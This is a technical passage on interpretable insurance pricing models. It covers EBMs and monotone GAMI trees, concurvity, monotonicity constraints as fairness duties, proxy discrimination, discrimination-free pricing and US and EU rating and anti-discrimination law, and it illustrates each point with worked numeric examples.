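An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from trees. The original algorithm fits small trees to the remaining errors, using one factor at a time in turn, so the trees for each factor add up to a single step-shaped curve. It then picks the pairs of factors that explain the most remaining error and fits their surfaces in the same way.

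*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* compares ten models of the cost of accidental damage claims from 2012 to 2021. The EBM with pairwise interactions had the lowest test deviance, 0.7318, followed by a boosted model at 0.7326 and XGBoost at 0.7332. Without interactions, the EBM scored 0.7356, close to the GLM's 0.7364, but the GLM used groupings derived from the EBM. A plain neural additive model came last, at 0.7447.

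The same paper shows how additive models simplify attribution. In a model without pairwise terms, the centred value of each curve is exactly that factor's Shapley value on the log scale, for the version that varies factors independently. Each factor therefore has the separate score that a list of reasons requires. By contrast, XGBoost's prediction for one policy in the study involved combinations of up to eight factors. If an additive model includes pairwise surfaces, an insurer that gives reasons has to list each pair or choose a rule for dividing its effect between the two factors.

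An EBM can be made monotone during fitting or afterwards. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* recommends fitting the model freely and then correcting a curve with isotonic regression. If the constraint applies during fitting, the algorithm may compensate through a correlated factor, which can hide the violation. The correction function infers a direction from a correlation unless the user specifies one. This is risky in insurance, where raw correlations often have the wrong sign.

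The correction does not change any surface, so InterpretML advises leaving out every pair that includes a factor that must be monotone throughout the model. In the damage study, for example, the curve for the bonus-malus coefficient generally rises, but on the surface that combines it with vehicle age, the values for older vehicles appear to fall as the coefficient rises. Removing such pairs reduces accuracy somewhat. Removing all the pairs in that study raised the deviance by 0.5%.

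### Monotone GAMI trees

Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, start from a constrained boosted model and turn it into an additive one. GAMI stands for a generalized additive model with interactions. The method

1. fits a simple additive model and uses its errors to choose the most important pairs,
2. trains XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, allowing only those pairs to interact,
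3. assigns each leaf to a curve or a surface, according to the factors on the path to it, and adds up the leaves, and
4. moves any main effect that remains in a surface into the matching curves.

Step 4 adds to the curves exactly what it subtracts from the surfaces, so the predictions do not change and the guarantee from XGBoost still holds.

Hu and colleagues compared the method with an unconstrained EBM on simulated data. With two interacting pairs of variables, the typical test error was 2.013 for the monotone model and 2.015 for the EBM, of which noise alone accounts for 2. The EBM's fitted surfaces visibly reversed direction in places. The true relationships were monotone, so a monotonicity constraint could be expected to add little error.

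The separate plots may still go the wrong way, as the surface for model B does. Hu and colleagues found small dips even in the main curves, caused by numerical approximation. They add that if the factors are correlated, the exact curve for a constrained factor need not be monotone either, and they leave open whether it should be. An insurer can avoid confusing a reviewer by combining the curves and the surface for a pair into one table. For model B, the table would show 350, 350, 350 and 550 euros, which never fall.

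| Model | What is monotone | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | Every curve and surface that includes the factor | The effect may be spread over overlapping terms |
| EBM corrected after fitting | The factor's own curve | The whole model is monotone only if no pair includes the factor |
| Monotone GAMI tree | The whole model | A single curve or surface may fall |

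*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) similarly reads an XGBoost model with trees two splits deep as a sum of curves and surfaces. On simulated credit data, pruning a constrained model to 7 curves and 15 surfaces reduced the AUC only from about 0.754 to 0.753. But the constraint applies to the full sum, so removing a surface can expose a decrease that the surface had offset. An insurer that prunes a constrained model should test it again for monotonicity.

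### When there are too many surfaces

An additive model becomes hard to read when each factor appears in several surfaces. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) reports that two earlier studies of the French motor data each identified five important pairs of factors but agreed on only two. Its own method finds eleven pairs in at least four of five data splits, including all eight from the earlier studies. Bonus-malus appears in three of the eleven, with driver age, vehicle age and vehicle brand. An actuary would have to combine one curve with three surfaces to see what a worse bonus-malus level costs one driver.

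The direction of the bonus-malus effect is easier to check than its size. Suppose moving up one level adds 0.10 to the curve, and the most negative changes anywhere in the three surfaces are −0.04, −0.03 and −0.01. The total change for any customer is then at least 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, so the price rises for everyone. Because each surface pairs bonus-malus with a different factor, this covers every combination of characteristics, including those no customer has had. Repeating the calculation for each level, which can be done in a spreadsheet, proves that the model is monotone in bonus-malus.

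The NAIC's appendix on GAMs advises reviewers to focus more on why an insurer included its interactions than on why it left others out. Reviewers may ask for heat maps of the interaction surfaces. An insurer that makes its curves from trees or neural networks should expect more questions about how it built them. The item on the functions that make up each curve is normally at Level 4, but may move to Level 2 if the functions differ greatly from those in mgcv, a widely used package for the statistical language R.

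### Different curves from the same claims

Correlated factors allow several sets of curves to fit the claims almost equally well. Suppose nearly all drivers in a portfolio got their licence at 18. In one model, each year of age multiplies the predicted frequency by 0.98 and experience has no effect. In another, each year with a licence multiplies it by 0.98 and age has no effect. Both models predict the same frequency for everyone licensed at 18, so those drivers' claims cannot show which is right. But a 45-year-old who got her licence at 40 pays 56% more under the second model.

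Monotonicity constraints narrow the choice of model but do not determine it. If the price may not rise with age or experience, they rule out a model that multiplies the frequency by 0.95 for each year of age and by 1.03 for each year of experience. They allow both of the models above and every mixture of the two.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity when it involves curves. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) illustrates it with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three of seven inputs. A neural additive model with the right three inputs had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with an input that only helped to determine the one it replaced raised the error to 0.539. An actuary looking only at accuracy could easily keep the wrong factor and draw a clear, persuasive curve for it.

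The choice of software can also affect the curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate algorithms can learn contradictory curves, and that models using very few factors can miss patterns in rare groups. The InterpretML project changed its software's default training method in February 2024 and warns that the new method may produce different curves.

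*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes reducing concurvity by penalising correlation between the curves during training. Zhang and colleagues found that the curves could still be related in ways that a simple correlation does not measure, and they prefer to show experts several well-fitting models instead of one. An insurer could do the same before filing, and treat any factor whose curve changes greatly between models as uncertain. The NAIC suggests that reviewers ask for measures of concurvity, but only at Level 3.

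### Readable curves still need reasons

An exact plot shows how the model uses a factor, but as the damage study notes, a faithful account of the model does not establish a causal relationship. In the study's severity model, for example, the rising bonus-malus curve shows that drivers with a worse claims record have more expensive claims, but the reason is less obvious than for claim frequency. These drivers may drive faster, or they may own cars that are costlier to repair in ways the vehicle factors do not capture. The curve would look the same in either case, so an insurer that files it would have to find evidence for one of these explanations.

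## What monotonicity does and does not do for fairness

A customer may understand a price and still think it unfair. Monotonicity constraints deal well with complaints about individual treatment, such as when a driver would pay less with a worse record. They do little about complaints that one group is treated worse than another. For example, drivers from one ethnic group may pay more on average than others, although the insurer never asks about ethnicity. Monotone prices can cause this difference.

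### Monotonicity as an ethical duty

*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) treats a monotonicity constraint as a way to build a duty into a model. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it follows a rule. Most statistical measures of fairness are consequentialist, because they judge a model by its results, comparing outcomes between groups. A monotonicity constraint is a rule that applies to each decision, whatever the group averages are.

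Wang and Gupta consider the duty never to penalise someone for a good attribute and the duty to favour the less fortunate when everything else is equal. To show how easily a model breaks the first, they trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, using only their undergraduate grades and their score on the law school admission test. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 more likely to pass than those with 3.5. An additive model constrained to be increasing in both inputs could not do this, and its test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% without the constraints. These accuracies are not very informative, because about 94.9% of the students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have scored almost as well.

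In insurance, a constraint that a better claims record never raises the price rarely conflicts with cost, since a better record normally means lower expected claims. But if poorer customers have more claims, a constraint that the price never rises as income falls would pull prices away from costs, and a US regulator might call the result unfairly discriminatory.

Wang and Gupta call monotonicity constraints necessary but "certainly not sufficient" for responsible AI. Every relevant input needs a constraint, but inputs without an order, such as addresses or photographs, cannot be constrained directly. Other inputs can be highly correlated with sensitive information.

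### When a worse event must weigh more

Pairwise monotonicity adds another duty: a worse event must weigh at least as much as a milder one. Chen and Ye justify it by appeal to justice, since a good society should reward and punish fairly. Their monotone neural additive model enforces it, along with ordinary monotonicity, through the slopes of its separate curves:

$$f_u'(x) \ge 0, \qquad f_u'(x) \ge f_v'(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

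where $f_u$ is the curve for the worse event and $f_v$ the curve for the milder one. Chen and Ye penalise violations of each condition, then raise the penalty weights and retrain until the violations disappear. An insurer that copies the published pseudocode should change its stopping rule, because as printed the loop ends once either of the two penalties reaches zero.

Chen and Ye tested the model on two public credit datasets.

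| Model | AUC, Taiwanese credit cards | AUC, Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Neural additive model | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Monotone neural additive model | 79.2% | 80.0% |

The constraints did not reduce accuracy, and they corrected faults that a lender would find hard to defend. In the Taiwanese data, the default rate rises with the length of the payment delay up to three months and then falls at four. Chen and Ye suspect that collection agencies recover some of the oldest debts, and that people with very bad records rarely get credit and so are missing from the sample. The unconstrained additive model reproduced this pattern, so it predicted less risk for some longer delays. On the other dataset, each factor's own curve rose as it should, but a payment 30 to 59 days late raised the predicted risk more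 than one 60 to 89 days late, so a borrower who was already 30 days late could have improved her score by waiting another month to pay.

The model enforces only the weak version of the condition, which applies only when a driver has equal counts of the two events. The strong version is harder to combine with an additive model. Suppose a first injury claim adds 0.20 to a driver's score and a second adds 0.05, while a first windscreen claim adds 0.10 and a second adds 0.03. The weak version holds, because 0.20 exceeds 0.10 and 0.05 exceeds 0.03. But a driver with one injury claim and no windscreen claims would pay about 5% more after a second injury claim and about 11% more after a first windscreen claim.

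An additive model can avoid this only if the smallest effect of any injury claim is at least as large as the largest effect of any windscreen claim, which is a severe restriction when effects diminish quickly. Chen and Ye therefore recommend modelling such factors together, even when the data suggest that separate curves would fit. They found no significant difference in accuracy on the credit data. The joint model is somewhat harder to read because one surface replaces two curves.

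*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) applies the additive model to criminology, education and health care as well as finance. In this line of work, "fairness" largely means that the model satisfies the required orderings. Chen and Ye left gender, education, marital status and age out of the Taiwanese model to avoid potential discrimination, but they did not measure whether its predictions differed between men and women, which can happen even when gender is left out.

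### A monotone price can stand in for a protected group

Suppose an insurer's customers belong to two equally large groups, defined by a protected characteristic that the insurer may not use. Customers in the safer group average 0.05 claims a year and those in the riskier group 0.15. Nothing else affects risk. The insurer may use one factor, which is either low or high. The riskier group makes up 20% of customers with the low value and 80% of those with the high value.

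A model that sees only the permitted factor will learn these frequencies:

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.07, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 0.13.$$

The price is higher for the high value of the factor than for the low one, so it satisfies a constraint that it must never fall as the factor rises. Each price also matches the average claims of the customers who pay it. Yet the factor has no effect of its own, and the model uses it only as a proxy for the group. A customer in the safer group with the high value is charged for 0.13 claims a year but averages 0.05. More data would only make the two estimates more precise. Of the checks an insurer or reviewer might run on the curve, only asking for a rational explanation has much chance of exposing the proxy.

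Actuaries call this proxy discrimination, or indirect discrimination. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, gave it a mathematical definition and proposed a remedy. (The group includes Wüthrich, so both developers of ICEnet took part.) Let $\mu(x, d)$ be the expected claims of a customer with permitted factors $x$ and protected characteristic $d$. The price of a model that ignores $d$ and the discrimination-free price are

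$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d \mid x), \qquad \mu^*(x) = \sum_d \mu(x,d)\,P(d).$$

The formulas differ only in their weights. In $\mu(x)$, the weight on each group depends on the customer's permitted factors, so the price reflects an inference about the customer's group. In $\mu^*(x)$, the weights are the same for everyone. With groups of equal size, the discrimination-free price in the example is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10 for both values of the factor.

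If the factor also has a real effect, the discrimination-free price includes it. The table adds such an effect within each group and shows what a monotonicity constraint does in a model that does not use the group. Each cell gives the prices at the factor's low and high values, in claims per year.

| Effect of the high value within each group | Model that ignores the group | Constraint | Constrained price | Discrimination-free price |
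|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07, 0.13 | Never falls | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Adds 0.02 | 0.07, 0.15 | Never falls | 0.07, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Subtracts 0.02 | 0.07, 0.11 | Never rises | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.08 |

When the high value adds 0.02, the model charges for a difference of 0.08, four times the real effect, and the constraint does not change this. The constraint matters only when the high value lowers risk within each group. In that case, it stops the price from rising and removes the proxy effect, but it also prevents the price from falling as it should. A monotonicity constraint can therefore limit a proxy when the group difference moves the price in the direction the constraint forbids. It has no effect when the difference moves the price in the allowed direction, as may happen with a factor that the insurer already expects to raise costs.

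An insurer can use both methods by training a constrained model on all the characteristics, including the protected one, and then averaging that characteristic out. The average of the monotone curves is also monotone because the weights are the same at every value of the factor. In a model that ignores the group, the weights can vary with the factor. In the last row of the table, risk falls within each group, but the unconstrained price rises because the mixture of groups changes.

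The method requires the insurer to know the protected characteristic, at least for the policies on which it trains the model, and some insurers may be unable or unwilling to collect this information. The total premium can also be wrong. Suppose riskier-group customers with the high value average 0.15 claims and everyone else averages 0.05. The overall average is 0.09 claims, but the discrimination-free prices of 0.05 and 0.10 average 0.075, so the insurer would have to raise all prices by 20% or weight the groups differently. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the groups' actual shares the most natural weights, but allows that others may be justified, for instance to make the total correct. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a way to combine the adjustments when there are several protected characteristics.

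Proxy discrimination also occurs in real portfolios. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a study of motor insurance data by the same researchers. Under standard pricing models, young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices.

### Three meanings of a fair price

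The traditional benchmark is actuarial fairness, which means that each premium equals the expected losses (*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, 2025). Fairness can also mean that a price contains no proxy discrimination, or that different groups pay the same on average. The table applies all three meanings to the prices above and to a new case in which risk depends only on annual mileage. In both groups, low-mileage drivers average 0.05 claims and high-mileage drivers average 0.15, but 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 have high mileage.

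| Price | Group 1 pays on average | Group 2 pays on average | Actuarially fair | Free of proxy discrimination | Equal between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk depends on the group; price uses the group | 0.050 | 0.150 | Yes | Yes, but it discriminates directly | No |
| Risk depends on the group; price uses the permitted factor | 0.082 | 0.118 | Yes, given that factor | No | No |
| Risk depends on the group; discrimination-free price | 0.100 | 0.100 | No | Yes | Yes |
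| Risk depends on mileage; price uses mileage | 0.070 | 0.130 | Yes | Yes | No |

The mileage-based price has no proxy discrimination, but its gap between the groups is 0.060, larger than the 0.036 gap the proxy produced. A test that compares only group averages would therefore rank the proxy case as fairer, which is the wrong order for someone who objects to proxies.

Giving up actuarial fairness lets competitors undercut the insurer, as a wrong monotonicity constraint does. For example, under the discrimination-free price, customers with the low value of the permitted factor pay for 0.10 claims but have only 0.07 on average.

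Machine learning researchers often use three stricter tests of fairness between groups. Statistical parity requires the same distribution of prices in every group. Equalized odds requires this only among customers with the same claims. Predictive parity requires the same distribution of claims in every group among customers who pay the same price. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues construct a case in which the price fails all three tests without any proxy discrimination. The natural price in this case is the average claims, which depend on one permitted factor. A second permitted factor affects only how much claims vary. The protected characteristic is correlated with both factors but has no effect on claims once both factors are known.

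It fails predictive parity because customers who pay the same have the same average claims in every group, but not the same spread around that average. It would pass a weaker test that compared only the averages. Statistical parity poses a more practical problem because it depends on who an insurer's customers are. If the useful factor is correlated with the protected characteristic at one company and not at another, only the second company may use it, even though it predicts claims equally well at both.

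A monotonicity constraint on a permitted factor guarantees none of these properties. In the proxy example, the monotone prices of 0.07 and 0.13 fail all three tests.

### Which kind of fairness the law requires

The general standard in US state rating laws is closest to actuarial fairness, because it forbids price differences that do not reflect differences in expected cost. The prices of 0.07 and 0.13 would probably meet it. A state may separately ban using a named characteristic, but the ban alone does not remove proxies for it.

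European Union law goes further on sex, barring insurers from basing prices on it directly or indirectly, according to Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*. If the hidden groups in the example were men and women, the prices of 0.07 and 0.13 would be hard to defend, since the permitted factor has no effect of its own. The mileage price would be much easier to defend, because European Commission guidelines allow factors that are correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. EU law on sex therefore addresses direct and proxy discrimination but does not require men and women to pay the same on average.

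US lending law does consider group outcomes. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and is always illegal. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy burdens one group disproportionately, and a lender may be able to justify it by business necessity if no less discriminatory alternative exists. Regulators and courts have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes between groups, while academic research has focused on error rates. A lender that chose its model by error rates alone could widen the differences in outcomes.

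The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) applies to external consumer data, such as credit scores, and to algorithms and models that use such data. According to JD Supra, it protects race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression. Under the statute, discrimination is unfair when the use of the data is correlated with one of these characteristics and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group that exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice, including losses.

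The example shows how important the second half of that definition is. The riskier group pays 44% more on average than the safer one (0.118 against 0.082), which a monotonicity check would not reveal. But the riskier group has three times as many claims, so the insurer could argue that the price difference is much smaller than the cost difference. A regulator who accepted that argument would allow a price based entirely on a proxy.

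### Colorado's outcome testing so far

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which implements the statute, requires insurers to have a governance framework for determining whether their external data and models potentially result in unfair discrimination "with respect to race", and to remedy any such discrimination that the Division's quantitative tests detect. This requirement does not cover the statute's other protected characteristics.

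The rule originally covered life insurers, and since 15 October 2025 it has also covered private car insurers and health benefit plans (Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025)). For car insurers, external data explicitly include telematics, such as a vehicle's location and speed (Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025)). A car insurer with a constrained GBM therefore falls under the rule if the model uses a credit score or driving data, but a model trained only on the insurer's own records appears to fall outside it. The rule does not cover home insurance.

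The Colorado Division of Insurance has not yet finalized the tests. In September 2023, it published a draft for life insurance underwriting (Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination*, 2023). The *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* has sections on estimating applicants' race and ethnicity and on testing approval decisions, premium rates and individual variables. In June 2026, the Division reissued a bulletin that exempts life, car and health insurers from describing quantitative testing in their annual reports until the Division adopts testing regulations. The rest of the regulation requiring those reports still applies to them (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*).

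Testing with estimated race tends to understate gaps. Suppose the estimate classifies 90% of each group correctly and its errors are unrelated to price. The measured averages in the example would then be about 0.114 and 0.086, a gap of 34% instead of 44%. A threshold for acceptable gaps would have to allow for this.

### Have constraints changed the gaps between groups?

No published study appears to measure price gaps between protected groups in insurance before and after adding monotonicity constraints. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Gupta, who used 619,327 requests by US teachers for project funding. They trained models to predict which projects the funding platform would label "exciting", with and without two constraints: a project could never score lower because its school was poorer or because it reached more students.

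For each pair of poverty levels, the study compared how often the model selected projects from the richer and the poorer schools. The table shows the largest gap in favour of richer schools, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap among all projects | Gap among projects labelled exciting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, no constraints | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 inputs, constrained | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 28 inputs, no constraints | 0.75 | 0.40 |
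| 28 inputs, constrained | 0.26 | 0.33 |

All the gaps were below one percentage point before the constraints were applied. The constraints reduced every gap, but by much less for exciting projects in the larger model. With more inputs, the model has more ways to distinguish rich schools from poor ones without using the poverty level.

These results do not carry over to race or sex in insurance. Wang and Gupta could constrain their model never to penalise poverty because the group characteristic itself was an input, but an insurer that may not use ethnicity as an input cannot constrain its effect in this way.

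Even a monotonicity constraint on the group characteristic itself does not ensure an equal or favourable average for the disadvantaged group. In one of Wang and Gupta's invented examples, each student scores either 1.5 or 0, and belonging to the poorer or richer group does not affect the score. The score is therefore monotone in poverty, since it never falls as poverty rises. But 90% of the richer group and only 10% of the poorer group score 1.5, so the averages are 1.35 and 0.15. Wang and Gupta proved that the ratio of the two averages cannot exceed the largest ratio between the groups' shares of any type of person. Here that limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which the example reaches exactly.

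This bound is of little use to an insurer. A price that ignores the group satisfies the bound's condition whether or not the price is monotone in anything else. In the proxy example, the bound would allow the riskier group to pay up to four times as much as the safer one, but that group actually pays 1.44 times as much.

Wang and Gupta also proved that making a model monotone in the group characteristic, by the smallest possible change to its scores, cannot worsen the average gap between neighbouring groups. The change can still worsen the gap between a particular pair, which grows from 0.85 to 1.2 in another of their examples.

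In *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020) come close to comparing discrimination with and without monotonicity constraints, though in mortgage lending. They trained GBMs of both kinds to predict which borrowers would receive a high-priced loan, but on the mortgage data they reported discrimination tests only for the constrained one. Among borrowers who did not receive such a loan, the constrained GBM wrongly predicted one for 31.5% of Black borrowers and 15.0% of White borrowers. This large gap remained even though the model was constrained to respond in sensible directions to income, debt and loan size relative to property value. Without the same figures for the unconstrained GBM, it is unclear whether the constraints narrowed or widened the gap.

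An insurer could test this on its own portfolio by tuning the constrained and unconstrained models separately, as Koklev did for accuracy, and then comparing average prices and average claims for each known or estimated group. Whether the constraint will widen or narrow a gap between groups is hard to predict. A constraint that counteracts a proxy will narrow the gap, but one that pools two bands of a factor can raise prices for a group concentrated in the cheaper band.
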